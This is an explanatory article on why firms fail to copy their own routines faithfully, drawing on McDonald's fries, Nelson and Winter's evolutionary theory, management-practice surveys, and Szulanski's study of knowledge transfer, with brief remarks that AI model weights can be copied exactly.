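# Why firms struggle to copy their own routines, and what exact copying of AI models changes

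## What is a business routine, and what counts as copying it?

A business routine is a repeated pattern of coordinated work by several people and their equipment, such as running a production line or opening a new store. Firms often grow by copying routines they already have. For example, a company with one good restaurant tries to open a second that runs the same way. The copy often differs from the original, even when one company owns both sites and wants them to match. Economists and management scholars study this partly for practical reasons, but also to learn whether good business practices spread through an economy in something like the way useful traits spread through a species. AI models are an interesting comparison because a company can copy a trained model exactly.

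### One standard of french fry

In 1954 Ray Kroc, who sold milkshake machines, negotiated the right to expand Richard and Mac McDonald's hamburger restaurant in San Bernardino, California, to the rest of the United States. Kroc had watched the brothers' restaurant operate, and his first outlet, near his home in Chicago, made money from the start. But he and his partner Art Jacobs could not reproduce the brothers' fries, according to *Entrepreneurial Learning Secret Ingredients for Business Success* (2009), an article from ATD, an association for workplace trainers.

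Some of the fry routine was easy to see. Schlosser's *Fast Food Nation* describes how McDonald's sliced Russet Burbank potatoes thinly and cooked them in special fryers that kept the oil above 325 degrees Fahrenheit. *My Hunt for the Original McDonald's French-Fry Recipe* describes a step that was easier to miss: the brothers cured their potatoes for several days in the desert air before processing them. Lisa Napoli, who wrote a book about Kroc and his wife, told The Dinner Party Download that Mac McDonald discovered this by trying different potatoes and ways of chopping and curing them. Neither account attributes Kroc's trouble to the missing curing step, but it is the obvious possible cause because Chicago has no desert air.

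econlife (2018), an economics blog, recounts that Kroc's franchises received the same russets and soaked and cooked them the same way, but some still served soggy fries. McDonald's researchers later spent millions of dollars on the problem and settled on two things that the shared procedure had not fixed. The potatoes needed three weeks in storage, and the oil should not rise more than three degrees above its lowest point during frying. An electrical sensor then kept the oil within that range.

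Written instructions covered only part of the fry routine. Other parts were in the skill of the crew who peeled and sliced the potatoes, and in the fryer. The habit of leaving potatoes out for days before cutting them also mattered, and apparently so did the climate of San Bernardino.

### Where a firm keeps what it knows

Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, described routines as a firm's memory, and much later work starts from their account. They argued that a firm stores its know-how mostly by using it. Workers remember a routine by performing it, much as a person keeps up a skill through practice. Files and manuals supplement those memories, as do machines and buildings that stay in place from one day to the next. Some machines even embody know-how that nobody can explain, although the machines work.

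A routine needs more than the memories of individual workers, because each job makes sense only alongside the others. In Nelson and Winter's example, a colleague may see that a crane's hook needs to drop and may know the hand signal for "down a little more", but neither ability is any use unless the crane operator can interpret the signal. On an assembly line, the signal can be the half-built product, whose arrival at a station provides both the material for the next step and the cue to begin it. Workers have to know their own jobs, but none of them has to know the whole process. A company with the right staff, machines and recipe therefore still lacks a working plant until the staff have learned to respond to one another.

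Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but cannot fully put it into words. The idea comes from the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, and Nelson and Winter give three reasons why such knowledge is hard to express. Some actions, such as a tennis serve, are too fast for instruction. Language describes the parts of a task one at a time, so it conveys poorly how they all fit together. And people often do not know why their own method works. Polanyi gave the example of swimmers, who stay afloat by keeping more air in their lungs than usual, mostly without knowing that they do it.

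That last reason probably matters most for copying. A skilled performer relies on conditions staying within some acceptable range, often without noticing them, and so cannot warn a learner about them. Mac McDonald seems to have known that drying mattered, but anyone who picked up the recipe without his experiments had no particular reason to record that it depended on the desert.

Tacitness is a matter of degree. Words are more useful for teaching algebra than for teaching carpentry, and Nelson and Winter note that people on the ground have talked non-pilots through landing a small plane by radio. Tacitness is also partly a matter of cost, and a firm usually has to decide whether putting the knowledge into words is worth the expense. Tacit knowledge includes more than manual skill. *Tacit Knowledge Taxonomy and Transfer* (Dinur, 2011) studied six transfers of practices inside multinational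 companies and sorted the tacit knowledge involved into nine overlapping types, including knowledge of cause and effect, cultural knowledge and emotional knowledge.

### The original as template

In textbook production theory, a firm can easily double its output by building an identical plant and staffing it identically. Nelson and Winter thought this was close to a tautology, because the hard part is making the second plant and its staff identical. They quote Polanyi on a new machine for blowing light bulbs, which was imported into Hungary and didn't produce one good bulb for a year, while its exact counterpart ran successfully in Germany. The story is only an anecdote, and it concerns a machine rather than a whole firm trying to copy itself, but it shows that perfectly matched equipment can still fail to produce the same results.

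A firm that already runs a routine has one large advantage in copying it, because it can observe the original at work. Nelson and Winter call this working original a template and describe how a firm copies it job by job. For each job that requires important and peculiar knowledge, the person who will do it in the new plant watches or trains under the person who does it now. Alternatively, the experienced worker moves to the new plant and leaves a trained successor behind. If the firm copies each job accurately enough, the new jobs will fit together because the old ones did, so no one has to understand the whole system or write it down.

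This takes people or their time away from the old plant, but the loss can be small when the plant has many other veterans. Even a few veterans can help a plant full of beginners a great deal.

Other obstacles are harder to remove with money. Some workers have spent years acquiring skills they cannot explain, and others are bad teachers. Some would rather not reveal how easy their job is, or which shortcuts they take. Nelson and Winter also describe a routine as a truce between people with different interests, in which they work and complain about as much as usual. A truce that depends on particular personalities does not move to a new site with the equipment. For these reasons, Nelson and Winter expected some "mutation" whenever a firm carries a routine to a new plant.

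Replication here means a firm's reproduction of its own routine with access to the original. Imitation is copying by an outsider. A rival sees the product, the prices and perhaps the profits, but cannot walk through the plant, so it cannot check the original when something goes wrong with the copy. How much this matters depends on the product. If it combines standard parts in a new way, taking one apart may be enough. If it rests on a lot of tacit knowledge, even the owner may struggle to make a second plant work, and an outsider will do worse. Imitators narrow the gap by hiring away the employees the original firm would have sent to start a new plant. Grandinetti (2022), in *A Routine-Based Theory of Routine Replication*, similarly argues that people who leave to found their own companies take with them a memory of the routine, which is a weaker guide than the routine itself.

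The line between the two is not sharp. Nelson and Winter mention firms that try to reproduce a routine in surroundings very unlike the original ones, and Kroc's fries look like such a case. He had access to the template, but it worked partly because of the air around it.

### Three things a copy can match

Whether a second site is a copy of the original depends on what we compare. It can match the original's written description, the way people there do the work, or the result. A site can easily match in one of these ways but not in the others.

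The written description of a routine can differ from the actual work. In one of Nelson and Winter's examples, the official working day runs from nine to five, but very little productive work happens before 9:30 or after 4:45, and everyone has learned to allow for it. A new branch that copied the rulebook and obeyed it would work differently from the original office. Even in the original office, if some of the staff suddenly went back to the official hours, they could disrupt the coordination that the others rely on.

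The organisation scholars Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland define a routine as "a repetitive, recognizable pattern of interdependent actions, involving multiple actors" (quoted in Grandinetti). Their approach separates the routine in principle, the idea that guides the participants, from the routine in practice, what particular people do on a particular day. A written procedure is an attempt to record the routine in principle, and they warn against mistaking it for the routine itself. They also hold that practice varies so much from one performance to the next that Feldman prefers to compare routines to the wind rather than to genes. Grandinetti thinks this goes too far, and he seems to be right, because if everything varied that much, nobody could recognise a repeated pattern. But their warning about written procedures holds even if practice varies less than they claim.

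A firm can also follow the same routine and get a different result, or change the routine and get the same result, and McDonald's has done both. Kroc's early franchises followed the same steps, as far as anyone had specified them, but their fries came out different. In 1966 the company began to buy frozen fries from the potato processor J. R. Simplot. Until then it had bought fresh potatoes from about 175 local suppliers, and restaurant crews had spent a great deal of time peeling and slicing them. Simplot's factories took over that work, which removed a large part of the kitchen routine, but Schlosser writes that customers noticed no difference in taste.

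Fidelity is how closely a copy matches its original, so anyone making a claim about fidelity has to say which of these they mean. A company may not want all of them. Nelson and Winter say that what matters is that a new plant works about as well as the old one, whether or not the two are the same.

A manager can safely ignore differences that don't affect the result, but it is often unclear which ones those are. Causal ambiguity is uncertainty about which features of a practice make it succeed. *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (Szulanski, 1996), a study of how practices move between units of the same company, takes the idea from the economists Steven Lippman and Richard Rumelt and applies it to cases where nobody can determine the reasons for a success or failure, even afterwards. The fries come close to that. According to econlife, sugars in the potato turn to starch during the three weeks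 of storage, while Napoli attributes the effect of the desert air to starch breaking down. Someone could cure potatoes correctly for years while believing either of these opposite explanations.

The receiving site's absorptive capacity also matters. This is its ability to recognise, take in and use new knowledge, and Szulanski, following Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, says that it depends largely on what the site already knows. A crew that has run deep fryers for years will probably learn more from a remark about oil temperature than one that has never used them.

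### Copying as inheritance

Nelson and Winter cared about copying because they wanted a theory of how whole industries change, and they compared routines to genes. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) describe their book as an application of Darwin's ideas of variation, replication and selection to firms. Selection here means a change in how common the variants are because some survive or spread more than others. It can build up improvements over many rounds only if three conditions hold. Firms, or sites within a firm, must do things differently. The more successful ways of doing things must last longer or be copied more. And the copies must resemble the originals.

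It is the resemblance that poor copying damages. Suppose that one restaurant in a chain sells 20 per cent more than the average because of how it runs its kitchen, and the company models ten new restaurants on it. If the new ones keep the whole advantage, they start 20 per cent ahead, and the next improvement adds to that. If they keep a tenth of it, they start 2 per cent ahead and most of the discovery is gone after one round of copying. The company can still raise its average by closing its worst restaurants, but it cannot pile one improvement on another for long. A poorly copied routine is a poorly inherited one. (The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary theory, separates the effect of selection from the effect of imperfect copying.)

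Nelson and Winter doubted that a firm could replicate its routines even closely, yet the book's formal models assume that a firm can expand by copying them perfectly. They acknowledged this and defended the assumption as a simple starting point. They also expected copying errors to usually do harm, because when many specialised parts depend on one another, a random change to one is unlikely to improve the whole.

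An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns input into output. They are stored in a computer file, so a company can copy them exactly even when nobody can explain how they produce that output.

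## How much do sites of the same firm differ, and do copied practices last?

Nelson and Winter expected a routine to change whenever a firm copied it to a new plant, but they supported this mostly with argument and anecdote. Later researchers measured how much the sites of one firm differ. Bad copying is only one reason two sites may differ. The firm may never have tried to make them alike, or it may have had a good reason to run them differently. It may also have copied a practice well and lost it later, which can't be detected by comparing the sites on a single date.

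### Factories that make the same product

Hayes and Clark (1985), in *Explaining Observed Productivity Differentials Between Plants*, observed that factories of the same company often differ widely in productivity and profit even when they make essentially the same products in the same way. They studied twelve factories belonging to three companies. Every month for several years, they measured each factory's total factor productivity (its output relative to all its inputs combined), and they related the results to its managers' policies.

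This design largely answers the objection that sites differ because their products do. It also accounts for how much labour and equipment each factory uses, and several years of monthly figures make it unlikely that a gap comes from one bad month. But a factory with better-trained workers or more reliable suppliers could still perform better without a better routine, and twelve factories are too few to separate many such causes.

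Chew, Bresnahan and Clark (1990) compared 40 operating units in the commercial food division of a large US corporation and found that the top unit was twice as productive as the bottom one, according to *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2019). That gap is very large for units of one division, but the comparison probably inflates it. The study measured output by revenue, so a unit in a town where it could charge more would look more productive even if its staff worked in the same way. The gap is also between the best and worst of 40 units, and two units picked at random would usually be closer together.

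### A survey of 35,000 plants

Case studies like these can't show how common such gaps are, since researchers may well pick companies with striking gaps. Bloom, his co-authors and the US Census Bureau surveyed about 35,000 manufacturing plants on their practices in 2010, and about as many in 2015. The law required plants to respond, and roughly three-quarters did.

At each plant, the manager or another senior employee answered 16 questions about monitoring, targets and incentives. One question was about how often the plant tracked its performance indicators, with answers ranging from "never" to "hourly or more frequently". Another was about what promotion depended on, with answers ranging from mainly things like tenure or family connections (the lowest score) to only performance and ability (the highest). Bloom and colleagues scored each answer between 0 and 1 and call the average of the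 16 scores a plant's "structured management" score. The average plant scored about 0.62. Some 18 per cent of plants scored 0.75 or more, and 27 per cent scored below 0.5.

The score is a rough guide to whether two plants share a routine, because two plants can both score 0.6 with quite different answers, and even plants with identical answers can run their production lines differently. Its advantage is that it can be compared across thousands of firms.

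A clerical mistake helped the researchers to work out how much of the variation was real. In 2010 the Census Bureau sent reminders to some plants that had already replied, and at about 500 of them a second person filled in the survey. A plant's financial controller might answer a few weeks after its manager, for example. The two scores for the same plant had a correlation of only about 0.55. If the two people's errors are independent, this correlation equals the share of the variation in scores that reflects true differences between plants:

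correlation = V / (V + E)

V is the variance of the true scores and E is the variance of the errors. About 45 per cent of the variation was therefore error.

Random errors in the scores make plants of the same firm look less alike than they are. Bloom and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the share of variation that the parent firm accounted for by 0.546, the share of the total variation that was not due to error. After the correction, the firm accounted for 58 per cent of the true variation, and the other 42 per cent was between plants of the same firm. (The study's summary rounds this to 40 per cent.) Multiplying 58 per cent by 0.546 gives the firm's share of the variation in the raw scores, about 32 per cent. Without the correction, more than two-thirds of the variation would therefore have appeared to be within firms.

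The correction assumes that the two people's errors are independent. If both people at a plant share a flattering view of it, the correction treats their shared error as a true difference between that plant and the firm's other plants. The researchers did at least find that how much the two people disagreed was unrelated to the plant's employment, its productivity or the number of plants its firm had.

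The share of variation between plants of the same firm also depends heavily on the firm's size. It was about 10 per cent in firms with exactly two plants and about 65 per cent in firms with 150 or more.

### Good reasons to differ

Large firms usually operate in more industries and places than small ones, and we wouldn't expect a firm to run a bakery and a steel mill identically. Bloom and colleagues therefore removed the part of each plant's score that its detailed industry and metropolitan area could predict. The within-firm share fell from 42 per cent to 19 per cent, and among firms with ten or more plants it no longer clearly rose with size.

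So the objection is right about more than half of the within-firm variation, and the 40 per cent figure alone greatly overstates how often a firm fails to reproduce its practices in comparable plants. But 19 per cent remains after allowing for industry and place, which is still a lot for plants that share an owner.

Even the lower figure could be too high or too low. Two plants in the same detailed industry can make different products, or one can be much older, and the adjustment doesn't remove such differences. It may also remove some real failures of copying. For example, a well-run firm might open a plant in a city where plants are generally badly managed, and be unable to bring it up to the firm's usual standard. The adjustment would attribute the shortfall to the city.

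Local laws are one reason place matters. In 2012 Michigan and Indiana passed "right-to-work" laws, which bar agreements that require employees to join a union or pay it dues. Plants there then began to tie pay, promotion and dismissal more closely to performance, relative to plants in neighbouring states. The shift was only 0.013 on the scale from 0 to 1, so such laws can explain only a small part of the spread.

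Plants of the same firm also differ because of acquisitions, which have little to do with copying errors. A newly acquired plant still has its previous owner's routines. Bloom and colleagues found a wider spread of scores in firms where more plants had recently changed owners, and their evidence suggested that a new owner needs at least three years to change a plant's practices significantly.

It is less clear how much these differences in management matter for output. Among plants of the same firm in the same year, a management score 0.1 higher went with about 0.7 per cent more output per worker, after allowing for capital, materials, plant size and education. Errors in the scores probably hide at least half of the true relationship, but even allowing for that, the effect is far too small to explain the twofold gap in the food division. Most of the difference in performance between sister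 plants probably comes from things the 16 questions did not cover.

The scores were better at predicting which plants would close. Within a firm, a plant whose score was one standard deviation (0.17) lower was about 5 percentage points more likely to have shut by 2015, compared with an average closure rate of about 12 per cent. The link was stronger within firms than across all plants. Bloom and colleagues suggest that a headquarters can shut a weak plant and move its work elsewhere more easily than market pressure can force out an independent one. They also think the spread of scores within firms reflects how hard it is to improve a plant that stays open.

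### Indian weaving firms nine years later

In 2013, Bloom and another group of co-authors published an experiment on Indian textile firms. It provides the best evidence of what happens to a practice after a plant adopts it, which a survey cannot show. A consulting company gave randomly chosen plants five months of free help with their management. The control plants got only one month, in which the consultants diagnosed their problems. Productivity in the plants that got the full help rose by 17 per cent in the first year.

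The plants that received help were chosen at random, so differences in products or markets are unlikely to explain the gap that opened up. But the practices came from consultants, not from another plant of the same firm, so the experiment is better evidence of whether a new practice lasts and where it spreads than of how accurately a firm copies a template.

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, went back to the firms nine years after the experiment. The plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but were still well ahead of the control plants. If the losses came at a steady rate, the plants lost about 7 per cent of their remaining new practices each year, though a single return visit is not enough to establish that the rate was steady.

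Two of the most common reasons people gave for dropping a practice were that managers had left and that the firm's directors lacked time. Both fit Nelson and Winter's view that a firm remembers a routine by performing it. A departing manager takes part of that memory away, and a practice that needs a busy director's attention may stop. These are people's own explanations, though, and it is easier to blame a manager's departure or a lack of time than to admit that nobody liked the practice.

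Many of the practices had also spread to other plants of the same firms, while few had spread from one firm to another. For anyone who expects copying inside a firm to fail, this is an important result on the other side. The firms passed on practices that they had only recently learned themselves, and they did so without another experiment to push them. Copying inside these firms was far from complete, but a shared owner evidently made it much more likely. (What gets in the way when it fails is a separate subject, with its own studies.)

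### What pizza stores learned from each other

Pizza stores show a similar boundary between owners. In *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, Darr, Argote and Epple (1995) collected weekly data from 36 stores in southwestern Pennsylvania for a year and a half. All the stores were franchises of the same corporation, but ten different franchisees owned them.

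The cost of making each pizza fell as a store gained experience. Economists call this learning by doing, and they can use it to detect knowledge that nobody has written down. If one store's costs fall when another store gains experience, the first has probably picked up some of what the second learned. Darr and his co-authors found that knowledge passed between stores with the same owner, but found no such transfer between stores with different owners.

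All 36 stores belonged to one chain in one region, so differences in product or brand are a weak explanation. Shared ownership may still have worked indirectly, since one franchisee's stores might be closer together or share managers who carry tricks from one kitchen to the next. The sample was also small, with only ten franchisees, and they were not randomly selected.

Knowledge does sometimes cross between firms, and the movement of managers seems to help. In their US survey, Bloom and colleagues compared counties that won a large new plant with counties that narrowly lost the contest for it. Management scores rose at existing plants in the winning counties, but only in industries that often exchange managers with the new plant's industry. This result and the pizza store findings are both consistent with know-how spreading mainly when people move, or at least when they are in regular contact.

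### How experience fades

The pizza stores also forgot quickly. Studies of this kind usually treat a firm's experience as a stock that grows with production and shrinks with time:

K(t) = λ × K(t − 1) + q(t)

K is the stock of useful experience, q is what the firm produced in the latest period, and λ is the fraction of the old stock that survives from one period to the next. If λ equals 1, no experience is lost, and a pizza made two years ago adds as much to the stock as one made yesterday. If λ is 0.95 per month, the firm loses 5 per cent of its stock every month and has to keep producing to keep the stock from shrinking.

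Forgetting therefore limits how far an old site can get ahead of a new one. With λ at 0.95 and steady production, the stock never exceeds 20 months' worth of output. A new site that starts with nothing and produces at the same rate would reach 46 per cent of that maximum after one year and 71 per cent after two.

Estimates of λ vary widely, even for the same industry. The best-known come from the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships in the Second World War. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a newsletter post, quotes César Hidalgo's summary of that research. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple concluded that the yards lost 15 to 25 per cent of their knowledge a month. Peter Thompson later controlled for other factors and put the loss at 3 to 6 per cent. At Thompson's rates, an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about one year at 6 per cent a month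 and nearly two years at 3 per cent. Hidalgo's figure of about a year is therefore right only for the upper end of the range. Under the older estimates, the yard would lose at least 85 per cent of its knowledge within a year.

Even Thompson's rates are much faster than the loss of practices in the Indian plants, but the two measure different things. A visitor can check whether a plant still uses a practice. A shipyard's experience includes small adjustments that make the work faster, and a yard could lose many of these while keeping every official procedure.

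A firm can forget because its workers get rusty or because they leave. Most of these studies had figures only for whole organisations, which could not separate the two causes. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated them using records of Mississippi ambulance companies' runs for injured patients between 1991 and 2005, which let them link performance to individual paramedics.

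Their model uses separate survival rates for the experience of people who stay and of people who have left. In an invented example, 90 per cent of the stayers' experience survives each period but only 70 per cent of the leavers' does. When someone leaves, the company loses 30 per cent of that person's experience. It would have lost 10 of those percentage points anyway as skills faded, and the departure accounts for the other 20. A new recruit's experience can also count for less than a veteran's in the model, which increases the loss from turnover.

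David and Brachet found that turnover and fading skills both contributed to forgetting, and that turnover had twice the effect. Ambulance work is stressful and badly paid, and companies struggle to keep paramedics, so turnover may matter less in a firm where people stay for decades. Still, the result fits what the Indian firms said about losing their managers. It also suggests that sending veterans to start a new site may speed up forgetting at the old one.

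### New outlets and old ones

Managers can also neglect a routine at existing sites because they are busy copying it to new ones. *Dual Demands, Attention, and Organizational Learning*, a recent article in *Organization Science*, examines this in a Fortune 100 franchise chain outside the food industry. Its monthly data cover thousands of US outlets over ten years of expansion. Each area office had to open new outlets with a standard set of required routines and check that existing outlets still followed them.

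Where an area office opened outlets faster, existing outlets in that area were more likely to depart from the required routines. The proposed explanation is that opening outlets and overseeing existing ones compete for the same managers' attention. In an older account of restaurant chains quoted in *Dual Demands, Attention, and Organizational Learning*, a district manager at the burger chain Hardee's estimated that opening one restaurant had taken over half of her time for several weeks, while she was still responsible for several others.

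Fast-growing areas may differ from others in ways that also affect discipline, such as having a tighter labour market, so attention might not explain the whole link. But as the attention explanation would predict, the effect was weaker where the area office had already dealt with outlets that failed to follow the routines, and where it was used to irregularly timed openings. Older outlets were also less affected.

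## Why do good practices fail to spread inside a firm?

The Indian textile firms passed many of their new practices on to their other plants without further help, but plenty of firms fail to do this even when the best site is obvious to everyone. William Buehler, a senior vice president at Xerox, said of high-performing factories and offices, "it just doesn't spread. I don't know why," according to *Breaking Down Barriers to Knowledge Transfer* (2020), a profile of Gabriel Szulanski by INSEAD, the business school where he is a professor.

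Managers had long explained Buehler's puzzle by saying that people don't want good practices to spread. A unit that has found a better method may prefer to keep its lead, and other units may resent advice that was "not invented here". If so, the firm should reward people for sharing and learning. Szulanski suspected that many units were willing to learn but unable to, and his 1996 study compared the two explanations. He called the difficulty of moving a practice within a firm "stickiness".

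### A survey of 122 transfers

Szulanski looked for companies that were already trying to move good practices between their units and had strong reasons to do so. More than 60 showed interest, 12 completed the first phase of the survey, and he accepted eight, including Chevron, Kaiser Permanente (a health-care company) and Rank Xerox (the European arm of Xerox). Each company listed practices that it had moved from one unit (the source) to another (the recipient). He told them to leave out anything one person could do alone and to prefer transfers that had run into difficulty. The practices included software development procedures, standards for technical drawings, and upward appraisal, in which staff assess their managers.

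For each transfer he sent one questionnaire to the source, one to the recipient and one to a third party who had seen it. He got 271 back (110 from sources, 101 from recipients and 60 from third parties), a response rate of 61 per cent. The responses covered 122 transfers of 38 practices. Three viewpoints are useful because a source and a recipient can each blame the other when a transfer goes badly.

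Szulanski measured the difficulty of a transfer mainly by asking what problems people had met, reasoning that they would have little to report if it had been easy. He also asked whether the transfer had run late or over budget, and whether the recipient was satisfied with it. Cost alone is an inadequate measure because nobody knows what the same transfer would have cost if it had gone smoothly. Two problems can also cost the same even though ordinary staff solved one by following a plan and senior managers had to improvise to solve the other.

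### Where a transfer gets stuck

Szulanski divided a transfer into four stages, and the survey asked about different problems at each.

Initiation covers everything up to the decision to go ahead with the transfer. Someone has to notice that one unit does better than another, find out how, and judge whether the method would work elsewhere. This often takes months. A typical problem is that the better unit can't easily explain how it gets its results. In some companies, the units don't agree on which of them is best.

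Implementation runs from the decision to the first day of use. The recipient may be unable to spare people for training, or may change the practice against the advice of those who know it. Sometimes the source knows less about its own practice than it seemed to.

During ramp-up, the recipient is using the practice but not yet getting satisfactory results. Newly trained people leave, and the recipient has to train their replacements in a hurry. The recipient's surroundings may differ from the source's in ways nobody foresaw. Visiting experts can help, but often each can answer questions only about their own specialty, and none understands the whole practice. This is consistent with Nelson and Winter's claim that a routine can work without anyone knowing all of it.

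Integration begins once the results are satisfactory, and the practice gradually becomes a habit. Temporary workarounds from the ramp-up can become habits too, leaving the recipient with a permanently altered copy. The recipient may also reconsider whether it wants the practice at all.

### Nine possible barriers

Earlier research suggested nine possible causes of these problems, two of which concern the practice itself. The first is causal ambiguity, which the survey measured by asking, for example, whether people knew why a given action led to a given result and whether manuals described precisely what workers actually did. The second is a lack of proof that the practice is useful, which makes it harder to persuade people to adopt it.

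A practice can be harder to transfer if its source lacks the motivation to share it, perhaps because the source fears losing a privileged position or gets no reward for its time. It can also be harder to transfer if the recipient doesn't regard the source as competent and trustworthy.

A recipient may lack motivation as well, which can lead to foot-dragging, pretended acceptance or hidden sabotage. It may lack absorptive capacity, which the survey measured by asking about its skills, technical and managerial competence, and whether people knew who could solve a problem with the practice. Or it may lack what Szulanski calls retentive capacity, the ability to keep a new practice going by retraining staff and correcting faults quickly.

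The last two barriers come from the setting in which the transfer takes place. An organisation is "barren" if, for example, a unit loses status by admitting a problem, or its managers find it hard to justify the expense of visiting another site. In an "arduous relationship", the source and the recipient find it hard to communicate and avoid working together.

### How the barriers compare

Szulanski had five measures of difficulty, one for the outcome and one for each stage, and nine measures of possible causes. To relate one group to the other he used canonical correlation, which combines each group into a single weighted total:

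difficulty = a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + … + a₅y₅

barriers = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₉x₉

The y's are the measures of difficulty and the x's are the measures of the barriers. The method chooses the weights (the a's and b's) that make the two totals correlate as strongly as possible. He first put all the measures on a common scale, so we can compare their weights. A barrier with a larger weight adds more to the total when the other barriers stay the same.

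The two totals had a correlation of 0.87, which means that they shared about three-quarters of their variance. The barriers had these weights:

| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recipient lacks absorptive capacity | 0.53 |
| Causal ambiguity | 0.34 |
| Arduous relationship | 0.33 |
| Recipient lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| Barren organisational context | 0.10 |
| Practice is unproven | 0.09 |
| Source does not seem reliable | 0.09 |
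| Source lacks motivation | 0.05 |
| Recipient lacks retentive capacity | −0.25 |

The recipient's absorptive capacity had about three times the weight of its motivation, and about ten times the weight of the source's motivation. Szulanski counts the top three as knowledge barriers. He includes the relationship between source and recipient because the recipient relies on it to get knowledge when needed. He concluded that firms fail to use what they know more because their units don't know how to learn than because they don't want to.

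The negative weight at the bottom is odd because it implies that transfers were easier when the recipient was worse at retaining practices. Szulanski points out that people reported on each transfer only four to eight months after the recipient began using the practice. That may be too soon for a unit to have built much around the new practice, so the measure may partly show how firmly the unit held on to its old one. A unit that retains its routines well has more to unlearn. This explanation is plausible, but the negative weight may also be a statistical artifact. Units that are good at retaining practices are probably also good at absorbing them, and when two measures overlap, this kind of analysis can give one of them a negative weight that means very little.

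### How far to trust the weights

The main analysis required complete questionnaires, and only 87 were complete, mostly because many people had skipped the questions about outcomes. Each transfer had up to three questionnaires, so the 87 could cover anywhere from 29 to 87 transfers. That is a small sample for estimating 14 weights, and a method that searches for the strongest possible correlation tends to exaggerate it in a small sample.

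To check the result, Szulanski first used the nine barriers to predict each measure of difficulty separately. They accounted for 40 to 51 per cent of the variation in each measure, after adjusting for the number of barriers. He then dropped the outcome measure, which raised the number of usable questionnaires to 142. The correlation fell only slightly, to 0.84, and the top three barriers kept their order. The smaller weights changed, and he accepts that the sample may be too small to estimate them precisely. The gap between the weights of 0.18 for the recipient's motivation and 0.05 for the source's is therefore weak evidence that the recipient's matters more.

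The same person described both the barriers and the difficulties, which could bias the results even in a larger sample. A manager who was fed up with a transfer might have rated the recipient as incompetent and every stage as hard. The three viewpoints don't remove this bias, because each questionnaire covered both barriers and difficulties. Reports of delays, overspending and disappointment correlated with reported problems at every stage (0.41 to 0.57), but these were also the respondents' own accounts.

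Some of the questions also overlap. One question about absorptive capacity was whether the recipient had the skills to implement the practice. Two of the questions about difficulty during implementation were whether the recipient knew what to ask the source and whether it could recognise its own requirements. The answers very likely correlate, and this overlap probably explains at least part of the large weight for absorptive capacity.

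A survey of this kind also cannot establish causes, because a bad relationship can be either a cause or a result of a failing transfer. Szulanski found it hard to get hold of abandoned or badly troubled transfers, so the survey mostly compares difficult transfers with less difficult ones.

### Are poor incentives to blame after all?

Before the survey, the strategy scholar Michael Porter had argued that incentives were to blame. In passages that Szulanski quotes, he wrote that a business unit can "rarely be expected to seek out know-how elsewhere in the firm". The unit that has the know-how has little reason to help either, especially if helping takes up the time of its best people. He concluded that units would be very hard to bring together unless the firm's reward system took account of this.

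The survey is evidence against the strong form of this view, in which motivation explains nearly everything. Szulanski measured motivation by asking whether each unit saw any benefit in 13 or 14 specific tasks, such as training the recipient's staff. The answers were highly consistent with one another, so random error is unlikely to explain the small weights on motivation.

But he had chosen companies that were keen to transfer practices, and motivation can't explain much of the variation among units when nearly all of them have enough of it. The survey also would not include a transfer that never began because one manager refused to talk to another. Motivation may matter much more in an ordinary company, where nobody at headquarters is pushing for transfers.

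Calling the arduous relationship a knowledge barrier is also debatable. The survey measured it with three questions, two of which asked whether each unit sought to collaborate with the other, avoided collaborating, or collaborated only when it had no choice. A unit that collaborates only when it has no choice seems at least as unwilling as it is ignorant. The survey also counted a source's reported reluctance to share crucial knowledge as a difficulty at the initiation stage, not as a cause of one. If we count the arduous relationship as a motivational barrier instead, absorptive capacity still has the largest weight, but the gap between knowledge and motivational barriers is much smaller.

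Motivation also looks more important when we consider the stages of a transfer separately. In *The Process of Knowledge Transfer* (2000), Szulanski argued that scholars should treat a transfer as a process instead of a single act. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, his research found that motivation and the source's perceived reliability were significant barriers in the first three stages. Absorptive capacity was the best predictor of difficulty during implementation.

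However, a highly motivated recipient could make things worse during ramp-up. Knowledge at Wharton lists turning away outside help, pride of ownership and unnecessary changes among the obstacles. A bonus for adopting a practice could therefore encourage changes that make the copy less faithful.

Incentives and knowledge are also hard to separate over a longer period. A manager whose pay depends on learning from other sites has a reason to hire and train people who can do it. Several years later the unit will have high absorptive capacity, and researchers who survey it will credit its skills rather than the incentives that produced them. The 1996 study does support the narrower claim that once a transfer is under way in a firm that wants it, paying people more to cooperate is unlikely to be enough if the recipient lacks the skills to use the practice.

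### Three waves at Rank Xerox

If the recipient can't learn a practice from a description, the firm might do better to show the recipient the practice at work. Nelson and Winter's account of the template implies this, and *Template Use and the Effectiveness of Knowledge Transfer* (Jensen and Szulanski, 2007) tested the idea at Rank Xerox. The study followed three successive attempts over eight years to spread practices across 15 western European countries, and measured how far the units in each country adopted the practices and how well those units then performed.

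The first and third waves succeeded and the second failed. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Knowledge transfer*, Szulanski said this was mainly because the second wave had no template, which made it harder to guide the national units or demonstrate anything to them. Top management supported all three waves equally, and the complexity of the practices did not seem to explain the difference.

The order of events makes this more convincing than a comparison of two waves would be. If Rank Xerox had simply been getting better at transfers, the second wave should have gone better than the first, but it didn't. Nor did the third wave go worst, as it should have if staff had been getting tired of initiatives. Still, all the countries in a wave received the same kind of practice with the same kind of help, so as evidence about templates, the study is closer to three observations than to 45.

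The waves also differed in their aims. According to an INSEAD teaching case, the first aimed to raise revenue and the second to redefine how the company sold. The second probably demanded more of salespeople, since they had to change how they worked. It centred on computer-assisted sales management. According to INSEAD's profile of Szulanski, it combined several practices that nobody had tested or used together.

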